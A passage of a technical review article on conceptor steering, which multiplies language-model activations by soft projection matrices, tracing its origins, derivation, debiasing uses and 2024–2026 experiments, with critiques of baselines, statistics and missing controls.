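# Conceptor steering: soft projection matrices as an alternative to steering vectors

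## Steering vectors, and conceptors before language models (2014 to 2023)

Conceptor steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. It multiplies some of the model's activations by a matrix, called a conceptor, whereas the more common method adds a fixed vector to them. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024), from the University of Groningen, proposed the method. *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (Jaeger, 2014) had introduced the matrix to control small recurrent neural networks. In the years between, other researchers used conceptors to remove unwanted information, such as gender bias, from word vectors and from the language models BERT and GPT-2.

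### Additive steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every layer, represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers share an activation vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, has 28 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, so changing the residual stream at an earlier layer can change the text the model produces.

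Additive steering makes such a change at one chosen layer:

h′ = h + βv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector and β sets the strength. Postmus describes two ways to obtain v in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, the bachelor's thesis that led to the 2024 paper. The first is to run the model on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as lists of words with their antonyms, and average the activations of each prompt's last token. The second is to subtract the activation for one word from the activation for its opposite, such as "hate" from "love". In the thesis's example, adding the antonym vector while the model reads "simple" leads it to answer "complex", although the prompt contains no examples of the task. Both methods use a small set of prompts and leave the model's weights unchanged.

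The method is not always reliable. Postmus suggests that this may be because it reduces a complicated pattern to a single point. An average of (5, 5) could come from a hundred activations close to (5, 5), or from a hundred spread along a line on which the first number rises as the second falls, and the steering vector would be the same. The average discards the spread of the activations and the correlations between their components. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) still makes a similar criticism, that existing methods either need supervised training or reduce a concept to one direction, though one method in its own survey, Representation Surgery, matches the covariance of the activations as well as their mean. Experiments are needed to show whether the discarded information matters for steering.

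### Several patterns in one recurrent network

Jaeger, then at Jacobs University Bremen, wanted a single recurrent network to store several patterns that unfold over time and to replay any one of them on command. In a recurrent network, the neurons feed back into one another, so the activity at one time step helps produce the activity at the next.

Jaeger's basic demonstration used 100 neurons with random connections. He fed the network four signals in separate runs: two sine waves, with periods of about 8.83 and 9.83 steps, and two slightly different versions of a random sequence that repeats every five steps. In each run he recorded the 100 activations over 1,000 steps. The activations for each signal occupied a characteristic region of the 100-dimensional space. For the five-step sequences, they lay in exactly five directions. For the sine waves, they extended in every direction, but their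 strength fell off roughly exponentially from one direction to the next, so a few directions carried nearly all of it.

He then recomputed the connections between the neurons, by a regularised linear regression, so that the network would reproduce the recorded activity with no input at all. (The connections are thus random only at the start, and fixed only after this step.) A network that has absorbed four patterns in this way behaves unpredictably when it runs freely, since nothing determines which of the four it should replay. The conceptor supplies the choice. At every time step Jaeger multiplied the network's state by the conceptor Cʲ of the pattern he wanted:

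x(n+1) = Cʲ tanh(W x(n) + b)

where x(n) is the list of activations at step n, W holds the recomputed connections, b is a constant, and tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The matrix damps whatever part of the state falls outside the region of pattern j, and the network settles into that pattern. The mean squared errors of the replay were 0.000033 and 0.000014 for the sine waves and 0.0040 and 0.0019 for the five-step sequences. The filter was therefore sharp enough to separate patterns that are nearly twins.

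The same mechanism also works for richer signals. *Conceptors*, an informal introduction (Jaeger, June 2014), describes a network of 1,000 neurons that stored 15 human movements from motion-capture recordings, each a signal with 61 components. Activating the conceptors in turn produced a continuous sequence of movements, and blending each matrix linearly into the next over a simulated second made the transitions smooth.

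### The derivation

An ordinary projection, which keeps some directions whole and deletes the rest, would have done for the five-step sequences. For the sine waves it fails. Their activations touch all 100 directions, so a projection onto every direction in use changes nothing and selects nothing, and any smaller number of directions is, as Jaeger remarks, essentially arbitrary. He therefore defined the conceptor as the matrix C that minimises

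E‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²

where E is the average over the recorded activations x, and ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C. The first term is the error that C makes in reconstructing the activations. On its own it would make C the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The second term penalises large entries and on its own would make C zero. The aperture α sets the balance between them.

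Let R = E[xxᵀ] be the correlation matrix, the average of each activation multiplied by its own transpose, without subtracting the mean. At the minimum the derivative with respect to C vanishes, which gives

(I − C)R − α⁻²C = 0

Hence R = C(R + α⁻²I), and so

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

The inverse exists for every finite α above zero, because R's eigenvalues are all nonnegative and the added term raises each one by α⁻².

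What C does is easier to see one direction at a time. R has a set of mutually perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the mean squared size of the activations along it. C has the same directions. If s is the factor by which C scales one of them, the objective along that direction is (1 − s)²λ + α⁻²s², and its minimum lies at

s = λ/(λ + α⁻²)

The factor is one half when λ equals α⁻², meaning that the typical size of the activations along the direction is 1/α. Directions with larger activations are preserved more, and those with smaller activations shrink more. As α goes to zero, every factor goes to zero and C approaches the zero matrix. As α grows without limit, the factor approaches 1 for every direction where λ is positive and remains 0 for the others, so C approaches an ordinary projection onto the space the data span (the identity, if they span everything).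 A conceptor is a soft projection in the sense that its factors stay below 1 at any finite α.

In a two-dimensional example with R = diag(900, 1) and α = 0.1, α⁻² is 100, so the conceptor multiplies the first coordinate by 900/1000 = 0.9 and the second by 1/101, or about 0.01. It turns the activation (10, 10) into about (9, 0.1).

The average of a conceptor's factors is its quota, which Jaeger defines as the trace of C divided by the number of dimensions. It measures how much of the space the conceptor keeps, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything, and is about 0.45 in the example. Jaeger used the quota to track how full a network of 100 neurons was as he loaded patterns into it one by one. The quota of the patterns' combined conceptor rose, except when a pattern repeated an earlier one. When the quota reached 0.99, the network was full, and the last pattern did not replay correctly.

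The name "aperture" comes from photography. Using aperture α gives the same conceptor as multiplying the data by α and using aperture 1, much as a wider lens opening lets more light onto the film. The effect of α therefore depends on the size of the activations. If a network's activations are ten times larger, the same conceptor needs an α ten times smaller. The right value also depends on the task. Jaeger used α = 10 for the four periodic patterns, but when he stored four chaotic signals in a network of 500 neurons, the best replays, as judged by eye, needed values between 630 and 1,000. Good replays came from a range of about one order of magnitude, so α only needs to be approximately right.

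### How this differs from adding a vector

A hard projection onto the first axis would turn (10, 10) into (10, 0), which is close to the conceptor's (9, 0.1). Unlike the projection, the conceptor doesn't require choosing how many directions to keep. Applying it a second time also shrinks the result again, to about (8.1, 0.001), whereas a second projection would change nothing.

Adding a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount and can introduce a component that was absent. Multiplying by a conceptor C changes an activation by an amount that depends on the activation itself. It can only shrink the activation's components along C's eigenvectors, so a component of zero stays zero and no component changes sign.

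The conceptor also discards information that the average keeps. R is computed without subtracting the mean, so a set of activations far from the origin contributes its average as a large direction, but only up to sign, since x and −x have the same product xxᵀ. For example, R = diag(900, 1) could come from activations scattered around (30, 0), from activations scattered around (−30, 0), or from a long cloud centred on the origin. The conceptor is the same in all three cases, even though the averages differ and the first two would steer a model in opposite directions. The argument from lost information therefore applies to both methods.

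A conceptor takes much more storage than a steering vector. For GPT-J, a steering vector has 4,096 numbers and a conceptor has 4,096², or nearly 17 million. De Jong (2021), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Diagonal Conceptors*, put the storage for one conceptor on 5,000 neurons at 200 megabytes and tried diagonal matrices as a smaller substitute. The diagonal matrices matched the accuracy of full conceptors in recurrent networks but were slightly less stable.

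### A mistake in the 2024 table of factors

Postmus's bachelor's thesis gives the closed form correctly, but its table of factors disagrees with it. The table lists a factor of 1 for a direction with λ = 1 at any aperture, whereas the closed form gives 1/(1 + α⁻²), which is about 0.01 at α = 0.1. The table also has no entry for λ above 1, although the mean square of an activation can exceed 1.

Postmus gives no source for the table, but it probably comes from a rule in Jaeger's report for a different operation, changing the aperture of an existing conceptor. In that rule, s is a factor of the existing conceptor and must lie between 0 and 1, and γ is the ratio of the new aperture to the old. The five cases in the table match the five in the rule one for one.

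| 2014 rule: existing factor s, ratio γ | New factor | 2024 table: eigenvalue λ, aperture α | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < s < 1, 0 < γ < ∞ | s/(s + γ⁻²(1 − s)) | 0 < λ < 1, 0 < α < ∞ | λ/(λ + α⁻²) |
| 0 < s < 1, γ = 0 | 0 | 0 < λ < 1, α = 0 | 0 |
| 0 < s < 1, γ = ∞ | 1 | 0 < λ < 1, α = ∞ | 1 |
| s = 0, any γ | 0 | λ = 0, any α | 0 |
| s = 1, any γ | 1 | λ = 1, any α | 1 |

Under the last line of the 2014 rule, which is correct, a direction that a conceptor fully preserves stays fully preserved at every aperture. But s = 1 corresponds to an infinite λ, not to λ = 1. This error misleads a reader who works from the table, but it doesn't affect a conceptor computed from the closed form.

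### Into language processing

The first use of conceptors beyond recurrent networks was a method for learning tasks in sequence. *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference by Conceptors* (He and Jaeger, 2017) used them to mark the directions that earlier tasks occupied in a feedforward network, and restricted training on each new task to the remaining directions. The network learned handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for the best earlier method.

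Conceptors were first used in language processing to remove unwanted components from vectors. A conceptor C keeps the directions in which a set of vectors is large, so its negation (NOT), I − C, shrinks those directions and keeps the rest. *Correcting the Common Discourse Bias in Linear Representation of Sentences using Conceptors* (2018) used this to remove the contribution of very common words from sentence vectors, and reported better results when the data used to compute C included a list of stop words. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) applied the same method to word vectors. In *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019) used it to reduce social bias, computing C from lists of gendered or racially associated words. It worked on ordinary word vectors, but the results were less clear for models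 such as BERT, which give a word a different vector in each sentence.

In *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022, published in 2023), Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc blamed that weakness on the choice of words. They collected BERT's vectors for gendered words in running text, dropped the outliers, computed C with α = 1 and multiplied the model's output vectors by I − C. Their main measure was SEAT, which tests whether sentences about, say, occupations lie closer to male or to female terms. A score of 0 means that the test detects no bias. BERT's average score fell from 0.620 to 0.311, while its average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 77.74 to 79.51. The 0.311 comes from the best of many combinations of corpus and word list; with the same corpus, scores of 0.35 to 0.40 were more usual. An older method called INLP, which trains linear classifiers to find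 the directions to remove, reduced the SEAT score further, to 0.204, but lowered the GLUE average to 76.76, so the conceptor's advantage was that it better preserved performance on language tasks. On a second test, of which occupations the model links to "he" and "she", one measure of bias fell from 38.3 to 22.3 and another rose from 11.2 to 27.0. On GPT-J, with settings not tuned for that model, the SEAT score fell only from 0.940 to 0.833.

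Yifei and colleagues also placed a conceptor after every layer of BERT. This is closer to steering, but they evaluated the model's vectors and its answers to set tasks, not text it generated. The SEAT score was 0.336 without further training and 0.280 with it. With further training, the GLUE average dropped to 76.71, about a point below unmodified BERT's.

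## The 2024 method and its tests on word functions

For a bachelor's thesis that Abreu and Jaeger supervised, Postmus inserted a conceptor into GPT-J as it ran and recorded which word the model produced next. Postmus and Abreu developed the thesis into a paper for MINT, a workshop at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, and revised it in May 2025. The paper adds a larger model, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Both the thesis and the paper also test combinations of conceptors.

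The abstract on the conference's website also lists toxicity removal among the tasks on which conceptors did better than steering vectors, but no version of the preprint contains such an experiment. The evidence from 2024 therefore concerns function tasks, which are simple mappings from one word to another.

### The procedure

The six tasks are giving a word's antonym, French translation, plural, past tense or capitalised form, and giving a country's capital. The word lists come from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* by Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), who had noticed that a language model's activations contain information about the task it is performing. They averaged GPT-J's activations over prompts full of antonyms and added the average at layer 12 while the model read a single new word. The model then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

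Postmus collects activations in the same way. For each task, he builds 100 prompts of ten random word pairs and removes the answer from the last pair. An antonym prompt might begin "early: late, hot: cold" and end "tall:". The model has to produce the missing word at the final colon, so its activation there, at one chosen layer, should reflect both the task and the word. The 100 activations form the rows of a matrix X, from which he computes the correlation matrix R = XᵀX/100 and then the conceptor C.

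The test prompt contains one word and a colon, such as "simple:", with no examples. When the model reaches the chosen layer, the program replaces the activation h by

h′ = βCh

and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

C by itself can only shrink an activation, but βC enlarges it along every direction whose eigenvalue λ exceeds α⁻²/(β − 1). Postmus chose α = 0.0125 and β = 3.9 after a search on the antonym task, which puts the threshold at about 2,200. The steered activation therefore grows, by a factor of up to 3.9, along directions where the collected activations have a typical size above 47, and shrinks along all others. Whatever the aperture α, C also deletes everything outside the span of the 100 collected activations, which covers at most 100 of GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions.

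Both methods also have a mean-centred version, which corrects for a peculiarity of language models: their activations don't scatter around the origin but lie off to one side of it. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, describe an activation collected for some behaviour as

x = af + b + v

where f is the direction of the behaviour, a is its strength in this example, b is an offset common to all text, and v is whatever is particular to the example. Averaging over many examples cancels v but leaves b, which may be large. They therefore average the model's activations on general text, call the result μ, and subtract it.

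The offset can outweigh the behaviour's contribution to the average. In GPT-2 XL, uncentred averages for fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories all pointed to the same words, including "enormous" and "immense". After centring, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted" and the sports vector to "victorious". On the six function tasks in GPT-J, centring raised the average accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly through better results on capitals and French, but it did not help at every layer.

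For a steering vector, mean-centring is a single subtraction. For a conceptor, Postmus subtracts μ from each activation before computing R, and applies the result as

h′ = βC(h − μ) + μ

so that C acts on the departure from the general average and leaves the average itself in place. He estimates μ from 200 web texts.

### How rescaling can start a task

It is not obvious that this should work. A steering vector adds information about the task to the activation, whereas a conceptor only rescales what is already there, and the prompt "simple:" contains no request for an antonym. A likely explanation is the angle of C's directions, though this is inferred from geometry rather than from the experiments.

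Suppose that all activations share the offset b = (10, 0) and that performing the task adds t = (0, 3). The demonstrations then give activations near (10, 3), and the main direction of C is the line from the origin through that point. The bare prompt gives (10, 0), which contains none of t. C acts along its own directions rather than the original axes, and (10, 0) has a component of about 9.6 along the main direction and another of about 2.9 at right angles to it. Removing the second component leaves about (9.2, 2.8), which includes most of t. The offset makes this possible because b and t always appear together in the demonstrations, so keeping the part of b along C's main direction also introduces t.

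Steering must also preserve information about the input word. The 100 demonstrations end in different words, so their activations vary partly because of the word itself, and C preserves the directions in which they vary most. If the program steers only the final colon, later layers can also retrieve the word from its own position through attention, which moves information between tokens.

The mean-centred version is harder to explain in this way, because it subtracts an estimate of b first. If μ were exactly b, the bare prompt in the example would become (0, 0), and multiplying it by any conceptor would still give (0, 0). However, μ is an average over ordinary web text, while every prompt in these experiments ends in a word followed by a colon. Anything these prompts share beyond that average could take the place of b. Measuring how much of t an activation contains before and after the multiplication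 would test the explanation directly.

### Results

Each experiment used 1,000 test items and ran five times, with new prompts and new test items each time. An answer counted as correct if the model's most probable next token matched the first token of the expected word. The thesis compares the mean-centred methods at layer 14, using settings tuned on antonyms alone. The paper reports the best setting and layer for each method. Three of the six tasks show the range of its results on GPT-J:

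| Accuracy on GPT-J (%) | Antonyms | English to French | Capitalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis: vector, mean-centred | 24.3 | 5.6 | 94.6 |
| Thesis: conceptor, mean-centred | 46.1 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Paper: vector | 20.5 | 18.9 | 93.2 |
| Paper: vector, mean-centred | 31.2 | 34.3 | 95.0 |
| Paper: conceptor | 52.1 | 59.0 | 96.7 |

The conceptor outperforms the vector most on tasks where the vector does badly, and barely at all where the vector already does well. The other three tasks in the thesis fit this pattern. On capitals, the conceptor scored 79.4% and the vector 57.4%; on past tenses, 91.2% and 82.9%; and on plurals, 95.1% and 87.1%. In the paper, conceptors also outperformed vectors on GPT-NeoX.

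Postmus found that conceptors performed slightly worse than the additive methods in GPT-J's layers 9 and 10, where every method did poorly. Conceptors did better from layer 11, and their performance peaked around layer 14.

The thesis's t-value for the average over all tasks at layer 14 needs correcting. It is given as 64.04, but the reported means (75.88 for the conceptor and 58.99 for the vector) and standard deviations (27.47 and 33.66), with 30 runs each, give about 2.1. The difference is still significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test, but by a far smaller margin. A separate analysis across all layers, which treats the six tasks as the units of comparison, gives p = 0.04. With so few tasks, the results on individual tasks are more informative than either figure. On five of the six, the gap between the conceptor and the vector is many times the variation between runs.

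The tests scored only the first token, so they don't measure how the multiplication affects longer text. Postmus also steered GPT-2 XL toward "love" and "weddings" and obtained grammatical passages on both subjects, but he presents these as unscored examples.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Tuning explains part of the gap between the conceptor and the mean-centred vector in the thesis. On English to French, the vector scored 5.6% in the thesis and 34.3% in the paper, probably because the thesis used a strength tuned on antonyms, which suited translation badly. The conceptor rose only from 48.0% to 59.0%, so its lead fell from 42 points to 25. On antonyms, the task used for the original tuning, the lead hardly changed, from 22 points in the thesis to 21 in the paper.

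The paper also tried more settings for the conceptor than for the vector, 24 combinations per layer against 8, and its table shows the best result for each. Picking the best of more scores gives the conceptor a slight advantage by chance. In the thesis, accuracy varied by about one percentage point between runs, so chance might explain the conceptor's 1.7-point lead on capitalisation but not a 20-point lead. A coarse grid could also have missed the vector's best strength, and the French result suggests that strength matters a good deal.

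The test items may also overlap with the demonstrations, since Postmus draws both at random from the same lists and describes no step that keeps them apart. The list of capitals has only 197 pairs, so the final words of 100 prompts would include about 40% of all countries. A steering vector averages those countries together, while a conceptor can preserve up to 100 separate directions, some of which may encode particular answers. The overlap could inflate the conceptor's score on capitals. It cannot explain much of the gap on antonyms or French, because 100 final words would cover only about 4% of the 2,398 antonym pairs and 2% of the 4,705 French pairs.

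A more serious objection concerns the additive baseline, an average of whole activations at one layer that Todd and colleagues had used only as a starting point. Their own method uses individual attention heads, the components within each layer that carry information from one token to another. They gave GPT-J prompts in which shuffled answers concealed the task, replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's average from correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then summed the average outputs of the ten most effective heads, out of 448, and called the result a function vector.

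On the same six tasks, with no examples in the prompt and the vector added at layer 9, GPT-J scored 5.5% without steering, 9.5% with the layer average and 57.5% with the function vector. Both methods add a single vector, so the layer average's low score is weak evidence of what steering with one vector can achieve.

Choosing a better layer and strength reduces that weakness. The thesis's mean-centred average, at layer 14 and with β = 2.3, reached about 59% over the six tasks, about the same as the function vector's score at layer 9. But Todd and colleagues added their vector at a fixed layer and didn't tune its strength, so tuning might improve the function vector too.

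Todd and colleagues report function vector scores of 48.2% for antonyms, 44.7% for French and 70.5% for capitalisation, in a table that does not name the model. The conceptor scores higher on all three tasks, but by only four points on antonyms. The figures are not directly comparable, since Todd and colleagues used a question-and-answer format and tested only words that the model got right when it had ten examples, though they found that dropping this filter changed little. A fair test would give the function vector the same prompts, test words and search over layers and strengths as the conceptor. Without that test, the 2024 results support only the claim that a conceptor beats an average of the same activations, not the broader claim that it beats additive steering.

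### The missing controls

Even in the comparison with that average, the cause of the conceptor's advantage is uncertain. Postmus and Abreu attribute it to the shape of the cloud of activations, which the conceptor encodes and the average discards. But the conceptor also removes most of the old activation, whereas addition leaves it in place and adds a vector to it. A bare prompt such as "simple:" could be followed by many things, including a definition, and the conceptor may do better just because it removes the parts of the activation that point toward them.

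A simple control would replace the activation with the mean of the demonstration activations, discarding the old activation and using no information about correlations. In the two-dimensional example above, this would do almost exactly what the conceptor does, because projecting any activation onto a single line gives a multiple of the same vector. If the control performed as well as the conceptor on real tasks, the shape of the cloud would have contributed nothing. The control might well perform worse, because it also erases the input word at that position, and the difference would then show how much the preserved directions help.

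A second control, a hard projection, would test whether the graded factors matter. It would keep the k largest directions of the same activations in full, remove the others and use the same β. The 2024 experiments include neither control.

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, the 2026 follow-up, again compares conceptors mainly with two additive methods. Its conceptors are computed from 200 sentences, so at most 200 of the graded factors can be above zero. On two Gemma models at α = 10, the factors add up to between 196 and 198 on average, so a typical nonzero factor is about 0.98. A hard projection onto all 200 directions would be nearly the same matrix, so grading can have contributed little there. It may have mattered more in 2024, when the best apertures for GPT-J were 0.0125 and, with mean-centring, 0.05, but it is impossible to tell without the sizes of the activations.

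### Costs

A conceptor takes more computation to build and apply than a steering vector, and more memory to store. Building one requires inverting a matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's width, so doubling the model's width makes this step take about eight times as long. The time is still manageable in practice, and *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* reports about 30 seconds per concept for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. At GPT-J's width of 4,096, with four bytes per number, a conceptor occupies 67 megabytes and a steering vector about 16 kilobytes. Separate conceptors for six tasks and eight layers would occupy more than three gigabytes.

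Much of this is avoidable when there are few activations. A conceptor computed from 100 prompts has at most 100 nonzero factors, so storing those factors and their directions reproduces it exactly and takes about 1.6 megabytes. Decomposing the 100 rows of X gives both the factors and the directions, which makes inverting the full matrix unnecessary.

Applying the full matrix takes nearly 17 million multiplications per steered token. This adds about 0.3% to the roughly six billion that GPT-J already needs for each token.

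Merging C into the next layer's weights in advance would avoid this computation, but the result would not be exactly equivalent to steering h. The next layer multiplies its input by three weight matrices to obtain the queries, keys and values that attention uses. GPT-J normalises the activation before it reaches these matrices, subtracting the average of the activation's components and dividing by their spread. Multiplying each matrix by C would therefore apply C after normalisation, which gives a different vector from steering h and then normalising it.

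The residual stream also bypasses the merged weights, so it would carry the original h to all later layers, whereas true steering passes on βCh. Merging would also lose the effect of β. Normalisation cancels any overall scaling, so β hardly affects what the next layer computes. It acts through the residual stream, where it sets the size of the steered activation relative to what later layers add.

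## Tests on sentiment, politics and depression in 2026

The 2024 experiments scored one word per prompt. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, a May 2026 paper by a team from New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, tested conceptors on open-ended text, using the Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. The tests covered sentiment, political leaning and the language of depression. The conceptor clearly beat the additive baselines on sentiment, but its advantage on the other two was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

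### One conceptor for both poles

Postmus and Abreu had built a separate conceptor for each task. The 2026 team built bipolar conceptors, which cover both ends of a concept. For each concept, they took 100 pairs of contrasting sentences, such as a positive and a negative one, and computed a single conceptor C from all 200 activations. In the case of sentiment, C therefore represents sentiment in general and does not encode whether a given sentence was positive or negative.

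They applied C to an activation z in two ways:

replacement: z′ = βCz

interpolation: z′ = (1 − β)z + βCz

Along a direction that C scales by s, replacement (the 2024 rule) multiplies the activation by βs, and interpolation multiplies it by 1 − β(1 − s). The difference matters most for directions absent from the training sentences, where s is 0. Replacement deletes them, while interpolation at β = 0.8 keeps 20% of their size. Interpolation can't enlarge any direction when β is below 1, but replacement can, and the team tried values of β up to 10.

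The score also treats the poles symmetrically. Half of the test prompts lean toward each pole, and steering wins on a prompt if an automatic classifier rates the steered text as closer to that prompt's pole than the unsteered text. The win ratio is the share of prompts won, so a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. A method with no systematic effect would score about 0.5.

### Win ratios on 500 prompts

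The main results come from 500 held-out prompts per concept. The last column gives each gap in standard errors, treating the two win ratios as independent:

| Concept and model | Conceptor | Best additive baseline | Gap | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 3.9 |
| Sentiment, 9B | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 3.7 |
| Politics, 2B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| Politics, 9B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
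| Depression, 2B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1.3 |
| Depression, 9B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

A gap must be at least about 0.06 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Both sentiment gaps and the larger model's politics gap meet this threshold, but the other three gaps do not. A paired analysis could be more precise because all methods answered the same prompts, but it would need the result for each prompt.

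These figures are well below those from the search for good settings, which used only 50 prompts. In that search, the best conceptor settings on the 2B model reached 0.82 for sentiment and 0.74 for politics. The team tried 63 combinations of aperture and strength per layer for conceptors and four strengths for each additive method. With 50 prompts, the best of 63 independent settings would score about 0.66 even if none had any effect, and the best of four about 0.57. The settings are not independent, so chance raised the best scores by less than this, but the held-out results are still more reliable.

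The published examples suggest that the sentiment conceptor may suppress the assistant's usual disclaimers as well as strengthen emotion. When asked what it loves most about its family, the unsteered 2B model replies that a language model has no family. The steered model answers as a person who has one, which a sentiment classifier would probably rate as more positive.

### An additive baseline without a pole

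One of the two additive baselines, called Addition, adds the average of all 200 training activations. The other is a variant of DiffMean. The standard DiffMean vector is the average activation for one pole minus the average for the other, so adding it pushes text toward the first pole. The team subtracted the average for random sentences from the average over both poles instead. Their reason was that the standard vector helps on one half of the prompts and hurts on the other, as a separate test of sentiment on the 2B model shows:

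| Method | All prompts | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar conceptor | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| DiffMean toward positive | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| DiffMean toward negative | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The altered vector treats both poles equally, but averaging the poles cancels most of what distinguishes them, so it is a weak baseline in a test that measures movement toward a particular pole. People who steer a model usually know which pole they want and can choose the vector's sign accordingly. Using the positive vector on positive prompts and the negative vector on negative ones would give an average of 0.68, above the conceptor's 0.62. The conceptor is also less balanced than the paper suggests, since its score of 0.48 on negative prompts is no better than chance.

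### Degenerate outputs

Strong steering can make a model repeat itself until it reaches its output limit. The team called a combination of settings degenerate if its outputs averaged more than twice the length of the unsteered model's. The share of degenerate combinations was 58% for Addition, 30% for DiffMean, 38% for conceptor replacement and 13% for conceptor interpolation.

The paper's introduction compares 13% for interpolation, the gentler conceptor rule, with 58% for the worse baseline. Replacement, the 2024 conceptor rule, broke down more often than DiffMean. Interpolation was more stable than replacement but had lower median win ratios on the 2B model: 0.40 against 0.52 for sentiment, and 0.38 against 0.50 for politics. The 500-prompt results are listed without the rule used for each score, so readers can't tell from them whether any one configuration was both effective and stable.

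The rates also depend on which strengths the team tried. Addition at β = 5 adds five times the average activation, which would make a typical activation several times its normal size. Interpolation was tested only up to β = 0.8 and can only shrink activations. A fairer comparison would tune each method to the same win ratio and then count degenerate outputs.

The choice between the two rules had the largest effect of the five design choices the team examined. Steering at every generated token, rather than once, raised the median win ratio by 0.06. Steering the attention component's output gave the highest individual scores, but steering the residual stream was more reliable across settings.

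### Quota as a guide to the layer

Every steering method requires choosing a layer, and trying them all is slow. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* proposes the quota, the average of a conceptor's scaling factors, as a shortcut. The researchers computed the quota at each layer with α = 10, then trained a probe (a simple classifier on activations) at the same layer using public data. They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

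On five of the six datasets, quota and AUC rose and fell together across layers, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 for Gemma 2B, 0.90 to 0.95 for Gemma 9B and 0.84 to 0.96 for Qwen 2.5 3B. On the sixth, Clinical Depression, the correlations were 0.15, 0.77 and 0.07 respectively. Its labels depend on whether a user posts in mental-health forums, so many individual posts show no sign of depression. The probe's AUC stayed between about 0.60 and 0.64 at every layer, so there was little variation for the quota to predict.

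The highest correlation, 0.96, has a similar weakness. It comes from a Reddit dataset where the AUC was about 0.96 to 0.99 at every layer, so the choice of layer hardly mattered.

*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, tested this more directly. Across five models and six datasets, the average correlation was 0.79, but it fell to 0.22 after controlling for depth and the overall spread of the activations. The drop makes sense because, at a fixed aperture, larger activations produce a larger quota whether or not the concept is easier to detect. Choosing the layer with the highest quota gave an average AUC 1.7 percentage points lower than choosing the middle layer.

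Good probe accuracy does not guarantee good steering either. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead measured how closely the activation differences from many contrasting prompts pointed in the same direction at each layer, and tested whether this predicted steering performance. Searching only the 15 layers with the closest agreement cut the number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best result by about 40% on average.

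### Whether a conceptor can do what addition does

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* makes the stronger claim that bipolar conceptors can achieve any effect that additive steering can. The evidence is geometric. For sentiment on the Gemma models, the ten largest directions of the pooled activations contain at least 95% of the standard DiffMean vector's squared length, while the ten largest from either pole alone contain about 10%.

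The conclusion does not follow, because a conceptor can keep a direction without being able to move an activation to any point along it. Suppose one of C's own axes runs from negative to positive sentiment, with zero halfway between, and C scales it by 0.9. Replacement with β = 2 moves an activation at −2 to −3.6, while adding a vector of length 5 moves it to +3. A conceptor never changes the sign of a component along its own axes, so it strengthens the sentiment already present, whereas addition can push toward either pole.

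The example depends on where zero lies. The May conceptors don't subtract a mean, so both poles could lie on the same side of zero, for instance at 8 and 12. Scaling would then push both in the same direction, and it still wouldn't let the user choose a pole.

A forced-choice test on politics fits this argument fairly well. The 2B model answered 300 questions, each with a left-leaning, a right-leaning and two neutral options. Without steering, it chose left 70% of the time, right 22% and neutral 8%. The conceptor raised left to 84% and removed the neutral answers, leaving 16% for right. When the team told the model that it was a Republican, the unsteered shares were 50% left and 44% right, and the conceptor changed them to 54% and 46%. The conceptor made the model more partisan both times but did not change its lean from left to right.

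The fall in right-leaning answers from 22% to 16% is harder to explain. If the conceptor strengthened the existing lean on every question, those answers should have stayed right-leaning. But later layers transform the activation further, so a rule that holds at one layer may not hold for the final answer.

In the November paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured the same contrast inside five models by editing their activations and scoring them with a fixed linear classifier. Adding the standard DiffMean vector raised the average score for the positive pole by 0.294 and lowered it for the opposite pole by the same amount, because a fixed shift must have equal and opposite effects with a linear classifier. Amplifying each activation with a bipolar conceptor cut to 20 directions raised both scores, by 0.030 and 0.032 respectively.

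Both poles can also be strengthened without a matrix. Amplifying each activation's position along the single line between the two averages produced gains of 0.134 and 0.145. The conceptor was more consistent, improving both poles in 56 of 60 held-out tests, compared with 38 for the single line.

### A direct comparison on generated text

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also compared conceptors with the standard DiffMean vector, a baseline missing from the May paper. Each of the five models responded to 596 inputs, and another language model, GPT-6-Luna, judged whether the steered or the unsteered response expressed the input's pole more strongly. Ties counted as failures, so a score of 50% does not mean steering had no effect.

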